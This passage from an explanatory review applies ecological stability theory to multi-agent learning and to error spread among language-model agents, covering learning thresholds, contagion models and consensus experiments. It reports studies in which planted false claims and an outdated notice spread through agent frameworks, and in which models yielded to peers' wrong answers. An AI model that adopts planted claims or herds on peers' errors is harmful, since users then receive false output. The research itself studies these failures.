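Whether nature works this way depends on how populations grow. If both growth and competitive losses rise in proportion to a species' abundance, as in the Lotka–Volterra equations, there is no extra self-regulation and May's result holds. Mazzarisi and Smerlak point out that the growth of individual organisms rises roughly as the 3/4 power of their mass, and that a similar pattern seems to hold for whole communities. If growth follows the 3/4 power while losses are proportional to abundance, losses again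 rise faster than growth, and diversity stabilizes the ecosystem.

### Testing one ecosystem instead of a random collection

May asked what usually happens in a large collection of random systems. Thorne argues in the 2026 paper that ecologists should instead ask what keeps a particular system stable, and replaces random matrices with Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function is zero at the fixed point, positive everywhere else and always falling over time. If one exists, every small perturbation dies away.

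Take a predator and its prey, and write y₁ and y₂ for the distances of their populations from the fixed point:

rate of change of y₁ = −y₁ + y₂

rate of change of y₂ = −4y₁ − y₂

Extra prey help the predator, while extra predators harm the prey four times as strongly. The plain sum of squares, y₁² + y₂², can rise at first, so it is not a Lyapunov function here. But if the predator's deviation counts four times as much, the quantity becomes V = 4y₁² + y₂². Its rate of change is

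8y₁(−y₁ + y₂) + 2y₂(−4y₁ − y₂) = −8y₁² − 2y₂² = −2V.

The terms that contain both populations cancel, so V always falls. The same calculation works for any number of species. If every species regulates itself to some degree, and one set of weights makes the two effects cancel in every pair, the community is stable regardless of its size or the strength of its links.

This approach drops May's assumptions that links are random and independent and that all species regulate themselves equally, but it keeps the fixed point and the restriction to small perturbations. It can't contradict the eigenvalue test, because for linear equations a Lyapunov function of this general type exists exactly when all eigenvalues have negative real parts. It helps explain why a system is stable and gives a guaranteed rate of recovery. Thorne presents the method as an extension of May's result, not a refutation.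 He does not apply it to measured food webs, where exact cancellation in every pair is unlikely.

Stability of this kind can still be fragile. Altieri describes a model of species competing for shared resources, in which a Lyapunov function guarantees an equilibrium. For some settings, the slowest recovery rate approaches zero, so the community remains at the edge of stability.

### A baseline for measuring structure

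In a later edition of his book, May wrote that ecologists should use the random model as a baseline and compare real systems with it to find the non-random features that stabilize them, according to Jacquet and colleagues, whose scrambling tests made this comparison. *Generalized modeling reveals stabilizing mechanisms in cross-feeding microbial communities* (2026) starts from the same view, that specific non-random features must underpin the stability of diverse communities.

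The baseline also describes what to expect where such features have not had time to develop. The bacterial communities came closest to it because researchers had chosen their members at random. AI agents that companies deploy side by side, without testing which combinations last, may be more like those communities than like an old food web.

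## Do learning agents stop settling down as more of them play?

In the standard model of learning agents, adding agents makes it harder for the population to settle if every agent plays against all the others, but not if each plays against a fixed number of neighbours. Theorists reached both results by studying games with random payoffs, much as May studied ecosystems with random links.

### How the agents learn

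Suppose that an agent decides every day which of several marketplaces to sell in. It keeps a score for each one and updates all the scores at the end of the day:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × reward.

The reward is what the agent would have earned on average in that marketplace, whether or not it went there, given how the others are behaving. The number α sets how quickly the agent forgets past rewards. At α = 0.1, a reward from ten days ago counts about a third as much as today's.

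The agent then chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(score/T), where T is the exploration rate. If one action scores 1 and the other scores 0, the agent chooses the better one 97% of the time at T = 0.3, 73% at T = 1 and 58% at T = 3. Computer scientists call this method Q-learning. Economists use a closely related method to describe how people learn simple games. In one common version, old rewards accumulate in the scores, so a long memory widens the gaps between scores and has the same effect as a low exploration rate.

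Learning has settled when the probabilities stop changing. Agents that explore settle at a quantal response equilibrium, where they favour the better actions but still try the others. As T approaches zero, this becomes a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. The drawback of a high T is that agents keep choosing actions with low scores. But a low T makes them react sharply to small differences in reward, and each reaction changes the other agents' rewards.

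### Opposed and shared interests

Whether these reactions die out depends partly on the payoff correlation, Γ, which measures how closely one agent's gains go with another's. Γ is 1 when two agents always receive the same payoff, 0 when their payoffs are unrelated, and −1 in a zero-sum game, where one agent's gain is the other's loss.

Take two agents that each choose between server A and server B. Write m for the probability that an agent chooses A minus the probability that it chooses B, so that m is 0 when it chooses evenly. Chan and Galla (2026), in *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game*, give learning equations for games with two actions. Near an even choice, they reduce to

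rate of change of m₁ = −2T·m₁ + a·m₂

rate of change of m₂ = b·m₁ − 2T·m₂

Here a is how much more agent 1 earns by choosing the same server as agent 2 instead of the other one, and b is the corresponding gain for agent 2. The equations have the same form as those for the two pricing agents. Exploration pulls each agent back towards an even choice, so 2T is the rate of self-regulation. The eigenvalues are −2T ± √(ab).

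If both agents need to meet on the same server, a and b might both be 1. The even choice is then stable only if T is above 0.5. At T = 0.3, a slight shared lean towards either server grows until both agents choose that server about 95% of the time.

If agent 1 is a guard and agent 2 is an intruder, then a = 1 and b = −1, and the eigenvalues become −2T ± i. As with the follower and the undercutter, the choices oscillate but settle, and they do so at any positive T.

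Two agents with more actions can behave much less predictably. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, simulated pairs of players with 50 actions each and random payoffs. Players in nearly zero-sum games settled if they forgot quickly. When the two players' payoffs were unrelated and their memories were long, their strategies cycled or became chaotic. Chaotic strategies never settle or repeat, and a tiny difference at the start grows until the players' behavior is impossible to predict.

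In the most complicated cases, an action's probability could fall as low as 10⁻⁷² and later rise until the player chose it often. Rewards fluctuated in bursts separated by calmer periods, so a calm period does not prove that agents have settled. Galla and Farmer conjectured that some games are inherently unlearnable, meaning that any learning method would end in such chaos. Their simulations used only one family of learning rules, so they can't establish this.

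### What happens as players join

With S players, each agent responds to all the others at once. Near an even choice, the two-action equations become

rate of change of mᵢ = −2T·mᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ·mⱼ.

This is May's equation, with payoffs as the links and 2T as the self-regulation d. If the payoffs are random with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the eigenvalues again fill a disc. A correlation between the two payoffs in each pair stretches the disc into an ellipse, which moves its right-hand edge. For a large population, the even choice is stable when

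(1 + Γ)·σ√(S − 1) < 2T.

With σ = 0.1 and uncorrelated payoffs, 101 players need an exploration rate above 0.5 to settle down, and 401 players need one above 1. A payoff correlation of −0.5 halves both thresholds.

Chan and Galla reached the same threshold by another method. They scaled individual payoffs by 1/√(S − 1), so the number of players does not appear in their formula, just as it does not in ecological models that weaken links this way. For Γ = −0.5 and the payoffs they used, the threshold is T = 0.25. In their simulations of 100 players, all players' strategies settled when T was 0.3 but kept changing when T was 0.1.

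The same square root appears in games with very many actions. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, studied games in which a player's reward depends on the whole combination of actions that everyone chooses. For unrelated payoffs, they found a stable fixed point only if

T > √(e(S − 1)),

where e is about 2.72. The unit for T is the typical spread in reward between actions when everyone else chooses at random. That spread stays the same as players join, so the threshold rises because more players can disturb one another, and not because the stakes are higher.

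At an exploration rate of T = 5, the formula allows up to 10 players, and at T = 10 it allows 37. Doubling the exploration rate roughly quadruples the limit, as doubling self-regulation does in May's formula. At any fixed exploration rate, adding players eventually makes the population too large to settle. As players are added, the range of conditions in which learning reliably leads to one fixed point shrinks towards zero.

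Two learning agents playing a zero-sum game settle down at any positive exploration rate T. With three or more players, Sanders and colleagues found chaos over a range of low exploration rates, even in zero-sum games.

The evidence for large populations is mainly theoretical. A game with ten players and ten actions each has 100 billion payoffs, so Sanders and colleagues could simulate at most five players, with four actions each. The unstable range grew as they added players, but the theory, which is exact only for an unlimited number of actions, somewhat overestimated this range for the five-player games.

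### Endless change or many resting points

When exploration is too low, the outcome depends largely on the payoff correlation. If it is negative, strategies usually keep changing, often chaotically. If it is positive, agents usually settle at one of many fixed points, and which one depends on where they started. For example, the two agents trying to meet on a server could settle on either A or B.

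In the second case, the population ends up locally stable, but the designer can't predict which fixed point the players will reach, and it may be a poor one. More players make a unique fixed point less likely, but chaos is the usual alternative only when the players' interests conflict. When their interests coincide, as in ecological mutualism, there are usually several fixed points instead. The result of Sanders and colleagues therefore does not mean that more players always bring more chaos.

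Chan and Galla found the same division with only two actions per player. For each setting, they simulated 20 random games with 100 players, running each game from 40 starting points. Above the predicted threshold, nearly all starting points led to the same outcome. Below it, strategies mostly kept changing in competitive games, while cooperative games mostly had several resting points.

They also found that built-in preferences help learning settle. With Γ = −0.5, players without preferences need T above 0.25 to settle, but 100 players with random preferences for one of their actions settled at T = 0.2. An agent that strongly favours one action responds less when others change their behaviour.

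In another version, some "fixed" players always took part, while others learned when to take part and when to sit out. A higher cost of taking part made the population more stable because the learners played less often. Replacing fixed players with learners at first made it harder for the population to settle. But at some costs, once most players were learners, replacing more of the fixed players made the population stable again. The learners then took part less, perhaps because there were fewer predictable players to profit from.

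### Counting neighbours instead of agents

All these many-player results assume that everyone plays against everyone else. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* (Hussain and Belardinelli, 2024) instead places agents on a network, where each plays a separate two-player game with each of its k neighbours. The resulting stability condition contains k but not the total number of agents.

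For unrelated payoffs, their condition reduces to

T > √(e·k).

This is the formula of Sanders and colleagues with the number of neighbours in place of the number of other players. In a ring, every agent has two neighbours, so the threshold is about 2.3 whether there are 50 agents or 50,000. If every agent plays against every other, the threshold is about 11.5 for 50 agents and about 23 for 200.

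The result matches the version of May's criterion with a constant number of neighbours, σ√k < d, and exploration again acts as self-regulation. Hussain and Belardinelli's condition is necessary but not sufficient for agents to settle.

To test the theory, they simulated 50 agents playing a variant of rock-paper-scissors. On a ring, an exploration rate of about 0.3 was enough for the agents to settle. When everyone played against everyone else, they needed a much higher rate. (The thresholds of 2.3 and 11.5 do not apply here, because they are for random games and use a different scale for T.)

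They then generated 250 random games and looked for the lowest exploration rate at which all the games settled. This rate rose with the number of agents in fully connected networks but stayed the same on a ring. Some games may have been settling too slowly to be counted, because a game counted as settled only if the probabilities were nearly constant in the last 10,000 of 75,000 rounds.

### Guarantees for whole networks

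Other results guarantee that agents settle, at the price of more exploration. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, proved that Q-learning reaches a unique equilibrium, from any starting point, if every agent's exploration rate satisfies

T > ½ × I × K,

where K is the largest number of neighbours that any agent has. I is the intensity of identical interests, which measures how far the payoffs of linked agents are from cancelling out. It is zero if every linked pair plays a zero-sum game, and then any positive exploration rate is enough. The three-player zero-sum games that became chaotic do not contradict this, because their payoffs added up to zero across the whole group but not within separate two-player games.

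In one of the test games, I is 2, so the guarantee requires T above 2 on a ring, whatever the number of agents. In a fully connected network, it requires T above 14 for 15 agents and above 999 for 1,000. The requirement grows in proportion to the number of neighbours rather than its square root because it covers the worst case, in which all the influences on an agent push in the same direction.

The simulations came close to the worst case. In fully connected networks, the exploration rate agents needed to settle down rose linearly with their number. The square-root formulas assume random payoffs, which partly cancel out, but these games used the same payoff tables on every link, so their payoffs probably cancelled out much less.

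High exploration rates keep the agents away from a Nash equilibrium. Hussain and colleagues therefore proposed starting with enough exploration for the agents to settle, then gradually lowering it. At each step, a coordinator reduces the exploration rate of the agent that could gain most by changing its strategy. When learning no longer settles, the coordinator stops and keeps the last equilibrium. In 500 random games with 15 agents on a ring, this method generally brought the agents closer to a Nash equilibrium. The coordinator must be able to observe all the agents and set their exploration rates, which the owner of a single system could do but participants in an open market could not.

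In real networks, agents rarely all have the same number of neighbours. *Convergence and Connectivity* (Leonte, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) extended the guarantee to networks in which each possible link exists with a certain probability. The exploration rate needed in these networks depends on the network's spectral radius, and the paper gives an upper bound on that radius that holds with high probability. The bound's main term is the average number of neighbours, and its other terms grow very slowly with the number of agents. With an average of 10 neighbours, the bound that holds with 95% probability is about 29 for 200 agents and about 33 for 2,000.

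The simulations used up to 200 agents. When each possible link existed with a probability of 5%, agents playing the rock-paper-scissors variant settled at exploration rates below 2, even in populations of more than 150, where each agent had about seven neighbours on average. At a probability of 75%, learning could fail to settle with only 25 agents, which had about 18 neighbours each. Designers who add agents would therefore have to reduce the share of possible links to keep the number of neighbours constant.

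### Other games and other kinds of agents

The payoffs in real tasks are not random, but Galla and Farmer argue that any particular game could be a draw from a random collection, so its payoff correlation and the players' memory give a good estimate of whether learning will settle. This is a reasonable first estimate, but a particular game, like a particular ecosystem, can have structure that makes it an exception. The guarantees avoid this problem because they hold for any payoffs, though they may require far more exploration than a given game needs.

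The assumption of very many actions seems less important. Chan and Galla's two-action games have the same three types of behaviour as games with many actions: one resting point, several resting points or endless change.

The speed of learning matters more. The equations above describe agents that adjust in very small steps, but large steps can cause instability even when agents have a common interest. *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (Metaxas and Sapsis, 2026) describes a game in which agents choose between two shared resources, such as roads, that slow down as more agents use them. Agents follow a rule called multiplicative weights, which shifts them towards the faster resource after every round.

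Suppose the two roads are alike and the travel time on each is half the number of agents on it. Near an even split, each round multiplies a small excess of agents on one road by 1 − λS/4, where λ is the intensity of learning and S is the number of agents. With λ = 0.05 and 100 agents, this factor is −0.25, so the excess switches roads each round and quickly shrinks. With 200 agents the factor is −1.5, so too many agents switch at once and the excess grows.

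The total number of agents matters because they all share the same two roads, so each new agent affects all the others. With enough agents, or fast enough learning, the swings can become chaotic. The average use of each road over time still approaches its equilibrium value, but the roads can still be congested on particular days. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* describes the result as persistent miscoordination and inefficient use of common resources, even though the agents' interests are strongly aligned. Agents with shared interests therefore settle down only if they adjust slowly enough. Metaxas and Sapsis note that forgetting old rewards can sometimes prevent the chaos.

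The equations also leave out chance: they use average rewards, whereas real agents learn from a limited number of encounters. *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that replicator dynamics, a closely related set of equations, misses random effects in learning and the effects of having a finite number of agents. Sanders and colleagues expected noise to make settling rarer, but reported that it had made no dramatic difference in the earlier two-player games.

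None of these experiments used agents built on language models. Such agents may not keep a numerical score for each action. They often choose by reading a written record of past events, and one message can change their behaviour more than many rounds of small rewards. Language models have a temperature setting that appears in the same type of formula as T, but it controls the choice of the next piece of text, not the choice between strategies. Raising it therefore does not necessarily make an agent explore more or return to its default behaviour.

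The thresholds for T therefore can't be applied directly to language-model agents. To use the underlying condition, researchers would need to measure how much an agent's choices change when a neighbour's do, and how quickly they return to normal when the neighbour's influence stops.

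## Do errors grow when more language-model agents read one another's output?

An existing error spreads more easily when more agents read one another's output, but agents that compare their work can also make fewer new errors. In 2026 several research groups modelled the spread of errors with mathematics much like May's, and one small experiment showed what that mathematics leaves out.

### How one false claim spreads

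*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models a group of agents that pass on a single false claim, such as the wrong name for a software package. Each agent reads the output of certain other agents, called its upstream neighbours. In each round, every upstream neighbour that holds the claim has a separate chance β of persuading the agent. An agent that already holds the claim drops it with probability δ, for instance because it checks a source or corrects itself.

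Write sᵢ for the probability that agent i holds the claim. Neighbour j holds the claim and passes it on with probability β·sⱼ, so it fails to do so with probability 1 − β·sⱼ. Multiplying these failures over all upstream neighbours gives the chance that none of them succeeds, written Πⱼ(1 − β·sⱼ). Only an agent without the claim can newly adopt it, so

next sᵢ = (1 − δ)·sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)·[1 − Πⱼ(1 − β·sⱼ)].

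The state in which nobody holds the claim is a fixed point. To test whether it is stable, suppose that all the probabilities are small. Then 1 − sᵢ is close to 1, and the neighbours' chances of success simply add up:

next sᵢ ≈ (1 − δ)·sᵢ + β·Σⱼ sⱼ.

Now draw up a table with a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 everywhere else, and write ρ for its spectral radius. The fastest-growing pattern of errors multiplies by 1 − δ + βρ in each round, so a small error grows if

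βρ > δ.

This resembles May's criterion, with δ as the self-regulation and βρ in place of σ√(SC). In May's model, the effects of random links partly cancel out because some are positive and others negative, but in this model reading a false claim never makes an agent less likely to believe it. In a fully connected group, ρ therefore rises in proportion to the number of neighbours rather than to its square root.

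### How many agents it takes

If β = 0.05 and δ = 0.2, an agent left alone keeps a false claim for five rounds on average, and small errors die out as long as ρ is below 4.

| Arrangement of N agents | Spectral radius ρ | Size at which small errors start to grow |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads everyone else | N − 1 | 6 agents |
| Two-way star (one hub exchanges messages with all the others) | √(N − 1) | 18 agents |
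| Two-way ring (each agent reads two neighbours) | 2 | Never |
| One-way chain | 0 | Never |

In the star, the hub reads the other N − 1 agents, and each of them reads only the hub. So a claim that goes from the hub to the other agents and back is multiplied by N − 1 in two rounds, an average factor of √(N − 1) per round.

In a fully connected group of 11 agents, the number holding the claim grows by 30% per round at first, so one mistaken agent becomes nearly four after five rounds. On a two-way ring, the number shrinks by 10% per round, so the expected number of mistaken agents falls from 1 to about 0.6 over the same period. As in the learning models, the size of the ring makes no difference.

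### What the measurements showed

Xie and colleagues tested the model on groups of five agents over five rounds, with 20 trials for each arrangement. They planted a random codeword and counted an agent as an adopter once its output contained the exact codeword. For each arrangement, they fitted β and δ to the average share of adopters over time.

| Arrangement of five agents | Fitted β | Fitted δ | Share of adopters at the end |
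|---|---|---|---|
| One-way chain ("layered") | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with some links back | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |
| Two-way star | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| Fully connected ("decentralised") | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The fitted curves were typically within 3 to 7 percentage points of the measured ones. This was an easy test to pass, because for each arrangement the researchers adjusted two numbers to match four averages.

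The fitted δ was close to zero everywhere. A random codeword is neither true nor false, so agents had no reason to correct it. But agents may also be slow to drop real errors. *From Spark to Fire* describes another test, in which researchers planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in six widely used agent frameworks. In five of them, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even though some groups included a reviewer. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites a finding that models made more harmful changes of mind in response to peers' wrong answers than helpful ones in response to right answers.

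The estimates of δ are also imprecise. For AutoGen, one of the frameworks, one fit to records of a spreading false claim gave 0.002 and another gave 0.10. Even at 0.10, an error would grow in a group of two, because two agents that read each other have a spectral radius of 1 and the lowest β in these AutoGen fits was 0.26. If these values are typical, group size affects how fast an error grows but hardly affects whether it grows. With the table's values for fully connected groups, an error initially grows by about 35% per round with two agents and about 145% with five.

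The one-way chain has a spectral radius of 0, so by the criterion the error should fade, yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents. The criterion describes the long run, but the trials lasted only five rounds, and with δ at 0.005 an agent keeps the codeword for 200 rounds on average. Some systems below May's limit also amplify a perturbation for a while before it fades. A low spectral radius therefore doesn't guarantee that an error will stay small during a short project.

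### Do links weaken as they multiply?

The thresholds above assume that β stays the same however many neighbours an agent has. The fitted values suggest that it doesn't, since β was 0.37 in the fully connected groups and 0.92 in the chain. When all four neighbours in a fully connected group hold the claim, an agent has an 84% chance of adopting it in one round (1 − 0.63⁴), which is no higher than the 92% chance with a single neighbour in the chain.

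This is weak evidence that links weaken, because the fitting method started every agent with the same probability of holding the codeword, which poorly describes a chain that passes it along one agent at a time. The fitted β may partly compensate for that mismatch.

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, show that whether errors grow depends on how agents communicate. Suppose a mistaken agent exposes each neighbour to its claim 0.12 times on average before someone corrects it, and a third of exposures lead to adoption. An agent with k neighbours then spreads the error to 0.04k of them on average. Errors multiply when this number exceeds 1, which happens above 25 neighbours. A shared message board works roughly like this.

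The agent might instead divide a fixed total of 1.8 exposures among its neighbours, for example by writing to each of them separately. It would then convert 0.6 others on average, whether it had 2 neighbours or 200, so extra links would no longer make it easier for an error to start multiplying.

Niu and colleagues simulated both cases with 32 agents. With fixed exposure per link, the chance that an error reached at least seven agents rose from about 5% with 16 neighbours to about 20% with 30. With a fixed budget, this chance still varied somewhat with the number of neighbours, even though the threshold did not.

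They also ran a test with six copies of the language model grok-4.3. One agent started with a false answer to a made-up question, and each agent had two, four or five neighbours. On average, 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 of the first agent's neighbours adopted the false answer, respectively. That is one third of its neighbours in each case, so the links did not appear to weaken as the number of neighbours grew.

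But the design of the experiment fixed that share in advance. The researchers gave each agent a reliability score for its own information and labelled the false answer 80% reliable. Two of the six scores were below 80%, and the model always trusted the more reliable source. The test shows that a mistaken agent with more readers can mislead more of them, but not how likely each reader would be to believe it in ordinary work.

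Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, measured persuasion more directly. They told an agent how many of its ten peers had accepted a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston and recorded the model's probability of accepting it too. As more peers accepted the claim, this probability stayed low at first, climbed steeply around a threshold and then levelled off. A plausible claim needed the support of about three expert peers or nine unreliable ones. Agents instructed to be trusting could accept a claim from a single peer, while highly sceptical ones never accepted it.

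A single value of β cannot describe such an S-shaped response. If one mistaken neighbour has almost no effect, the state without errors is locally stable however many agents there are, but a larger group of mistaken agents can still cause errors to spread through the population. In a simulation of 30 agents that used these measured responses, the same claim sometimes spread to nearly all of them and sometimes to only a few, under identical conditions.

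The arrangement of links also affected how far the claim spread, in a way the spectral radius does not capture. When an agent's neighbours tended to be neighbours of one another, the claim reached 67% of agents on average. It reached 43% in random networks with the same average number of neighbours, although their spectral radius is at least as high. Tight clusters let several neighbours support the claim at once, as an S-shaped response requires.

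Banerjee and Moghaddas assumed, without testing, that the simulated agents responded to the share of their neighbours who believed the claim, so each neighbour had less influence as an agent gained more of them. They also found that a false consensus was hard to undo. They added permanent believers until the whole population accepted the claim, and when they removed those believers, the population still fully accepted it. The results held for two models and two topics, but both models were small, with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

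Measuring links one at a time also has problems. In *Contagion Networks*, Liu (2026) studied the spread of preferences rather than false claims. Each of three agents used a mix of five strategies, such as reasoning step by step, and shifted towards whichever won when the agents judged one another's answers. Link strength was the relative change in one agent's mix after 20 rounds of judging by another. For three copies of the same model, the average strengths ranged from 0.14 to 0.30.

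Liu concluded that preferences die out along a chain but build up in a fully connected group. Multiplying three successive links in the chain gave about 0.013, while the matrix for the full group had a spectral radius of 1.39. These figures are not comparable because Liu's matrix has 1s on its diagonal, so any loop of positive links pushes the spectral radius above 1, however weak the links are.

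The measured build-up was small too. In the fully connected group, the diversity of the agents' strategies fell by 0.9% to 1.6%. Liu also replaced the judges with coin flips. In one comparison, the average link strength was 0.13 with coin flips and 0.20 with real judges. In another, it was 0.17 with coin flips and 0.15 with real judges. Much of the apparent influence may therefore have been random drift.

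### Why the steadiest network made the largest errors

The models so far follow something already in the network, but agents also make new mistakes. Parks and Alharthi (2026) found in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* that these mistakes can reverse the ranking of networks.

Their agents updated a small record over 12 steps. The record held a number, a letter and a level from 1 to 9, and fixed rules determined each new value from the old ones. In the chain, one agent carried out each step and handed the record to the next. In the star, four agents worked independently on each step and a judge combined their answers. In the mesh, four agents proposed answers, read one another's proposals, revised their own and then took a majority vote.

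Parks and Alharthi calculated the spectral radius of a matrix that adds up each agent's influence over all later steps. The radius was 1 for the chain and 10 for the other two, so the chain should have been the steadiest. They then ran 100 trials of each arrangement and added up how far the number was from its correct value at every step.

| Arrangement | Spectral radius | Average accumulated error | Average change in the final number after a push of 15 |
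|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 2,094 | 238 |
| Mesh | 10 | 1,241 | 247 |
| Star | 10 | 1,184 | 444 |

The chain had by far the largest accumulated error. They explain this by assuming that each agent adds a small random error with standard deviation σ to the number it receives. In a chain, no agent removes the earlier errors, so after t steps the number contains t of them. If the errors are independent, their variances add up to tσ², so the typical error is σ√t. With σ = 1, the typical error after 12 steps is about 3.5, and the typical errors at all 12 steps add up to about 29.

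If k agents work on each step and the group averages their answers, the variance of each new error falls from σ² to σ²/k, and every later error shrinks by a factor of √k. With four agents, the total of 29 would fall to about 15. The model therefore predicts that the chain's error will be twice that of the star or the mesh. In the experiment, it was 1.77 times the star's and 1.69 times the mesh's.

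Averaging helps less when agents make the same mistakes, as copies of one model often do. If c is the correlation between their errors, the benefit of averaging falls from √k to

√(k / [1 + (k − 1)c]).

With a correlation of c = 0.5, four agents reduce errors by a factor of only 1.26, and adding more agents cannot raise that factor above 1.41. If the rest of the model holds, the measured ratio of 1.77 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09.

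There are reasons to doubt that the derivation explains the chain's disadvantage. It assumes that errors are small and that the task does not magnify them, but one of the rules multiplies the number by 1.25. The chain's errors were also large, averaging about 175 per step, even though correct use of the rules brings the number itself below about 120. Large blunders, such as getting the letter wrong, probably contributed more than small random errors. The judge and the majority vote also did not calculate averages. Finally, the chain called the model once per step, compared with five times in the star and eight in the mesh, so part of its disadvantage may come from making fewer calls.

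The study tested only three arrangements, on one task and with one 7-billion-parameter model. But its basic observation holds, because the chain made clearly larger errors despite having the lowest spectral radius.

The last column of the table shows what happened when the researchers added 15 to the number, which is closer to the kind of perturbation that a spectral radius describes. The chain was the least sensitive to this change and the star the most. But the chain and mesh differed only slightly, and two runs can end differently even without a perturbation.

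### Amplification and accumulation in one equation

Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, combines both processes in a model of hallucinations, the false statements that language models invent. If all agents are alike, the model reduces to

next h = r·h + e,

where h is the share of an agent's statements that are false, r is the factor by which existing errors multiply per round, and e is the share of new errors. Amplification depends on r alone. If r is below 1, any single error fades, but new ones keep arriving and h settles at e/(1 − r). With e at 1%, h settles at 2% if r is 0.5 and at 10% if r is 0.9. If r is exactly 1, h rises by one percentage point per round, and if r is above 1 the growth accelerates.

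A spectral radius estimates r, how much existing error carries over at each handover, but not e, the new error each agent adds. It therefore could not predict the accumulated error in Parks and Alharthi's experiment, where each handover passed on all the previous errors and added one agent's new ones.

Jamshidi tested groups of six agents, built from three different models, on 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. With planted false claims, the share of false statements grew by 18% between the first and last rounds on a ring, by 37% in a fully connected group and by 45% in a network with a few well-connected hubs. On the ring, each false claim led to an estimated 0.86 further ones, too few for false claims to sustain themselves without new errors. The share of false statements can still rise in that case if new errors keep arriving and the share has not yet reached its final level.

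Larger groups also did worse when they contained planted claims. The share of false statements rose from 9.4% to 15.7% as Jamshidi increased the number of agents from 3 to 12. Without planted claims, errors among six agents did not grow between rounds, though Jamshidi reports a 6% fall in one place and no change in another. These experiments show that larger groups can spread an existing error further, but not that they drift into error by themselves.

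Adding neighbours can both raise r and lower e, so an intermediate number may keep errors lowest. Suppose β = 0.02, δ = 0.2, and comparing answers with k neighbours divides new errors by √k. If e is 1% with one neighbour, the share of errors settles at about 5.6%. It falls to 4.1% with three neighbours but rises to about 17% with nine, and with ten or more the errors never settle at a low level. These figures are only illustrative, because the √k rule applies to numbers that agents average, not to false claims.

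Niu and colleagues found a similar trade-off using majority votes. If each agent is right 65% of the time and makes mistakes independently, an agent needs answers from 16 neighbours for the majority to be right 90% of the time. With an exposure of 0.12 per link and a one-third chance of adoption, errors start to multiply above 25 neighbours, so a network with 16 to 24 neighbours per agent is both accurate enough and stable. If the chance of adoption is two thirds, errors multiply with 13 or more neighbours, so no arrangement of links meets both requirements.

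## What happens when groups of language-model agents are made larger?

In controlled experiments, larger groups of language-model agents often behave more predictably, but they can settle on a biased convention or on behaviour that leaves everyone worse off. Some older models fail to reach agreement in large groups, though several newer ones do not have this problem. Most of the experiments that changed the number of agents also changed how much each agent had to read, how many others it dealt with or how much its own choice affected the outcome.

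### Is there a maximum size for agreement?

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) tested whether agents could agree on something arbitrary. Each agent held one of two opinions with meaningless names, and the group began evenly split. At each step, a randomly chosen agent read a list of all the other agents' opinions and decided whether to keep or change its own.

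Write m for the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second. For nearly all the models, the choices closely followed

probability of choosing the first opinion = ½[1 + tanh(F·m)],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. F is the majority force, which measures how strongly agents follow the majority. At F = 0 they choose at random.

Near an even split, tanh(F·m) is about F·m, so each round of choices multiplies a small lean by F. The lean grows if F is above 1 and fades if F is below 1. The group can therefore agree only if the even split is unstable, whereas May treated local stability as the mark of a healthy ecosystem.

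Unanimity requires a stronger majority force. Even when everyone agrees, an agent picks the other opinion with a probability of about e^(−2F). A group of S agents then produces about S·e^(−2F) dissenters per round, which is less than one only if

F > ½ ln S.

De Marzo and colleagues derived the same threshold from the size of random fluctuations. With F = 2, a group of 30 produces about one dissenter every two rounds, and a group of 1,000 produces about 18 every round.

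For most models, F fell as the group grew, while the threshold rose. The two crossed at a critical size of about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. The time needed to agree grows slowly with the number of agents below the critical size and exponentially above it, so in practice groups larger than the critical size never agree.

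In another simulation, De Marzo and colleagues split a group in two whenever its members failed to agree in time. A group of 150 Llama agents kept dividing until the parts were small enough to agree.

Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, repeated the measurement with six models, some of them newer. The majority force stayed above 1 at every size for Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and a DeepSeek model, so Itkin found no critical size for them. The force still declined for the other three models, with critical sizes of about 900 for GPT-4o and about 1,600 for both GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B.

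These sizes are not comparable with the earlier ones, partly because Itkin tested only whether F falls below 1, which is an easier test than unanimity. For example, the DeepSeek model's majority force was about 1.9 at every size, which is enough for about 97% of a large group to share an opinion, but unanimity becomes unlikely above about 45 agents.

Itkin also looked for the cause of the decline. Models followed a three-to-one majority perfectly in lists of any length and struggled only with narrow majorities. When Itkin added the vote count to GPT-4o's prompt, its majority force stopped falling. Itkin concludes that the critical size reflects difficulty in reading a long list rather than opinion dynamics.

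That explanation may be incomplete. GPT-4o could name the more common opinion in a long list when asked only that, and De Marzo and colleagues also found no major decline in simple counting. The model may identify the majority but use that information less reliably when choosing its own opinion. Either way, a designer can remove the limit by supplying a count, without reducing the number of agents.

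### Why large groups become predictable

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) uses a naming game in which agents meet in random pairs and try to choose the same word. Both gain 100 points if their words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt includes at most its last five encounters and doesn't mention that it belongs to a larger population, so adding agents doesn't make the prompt longer.

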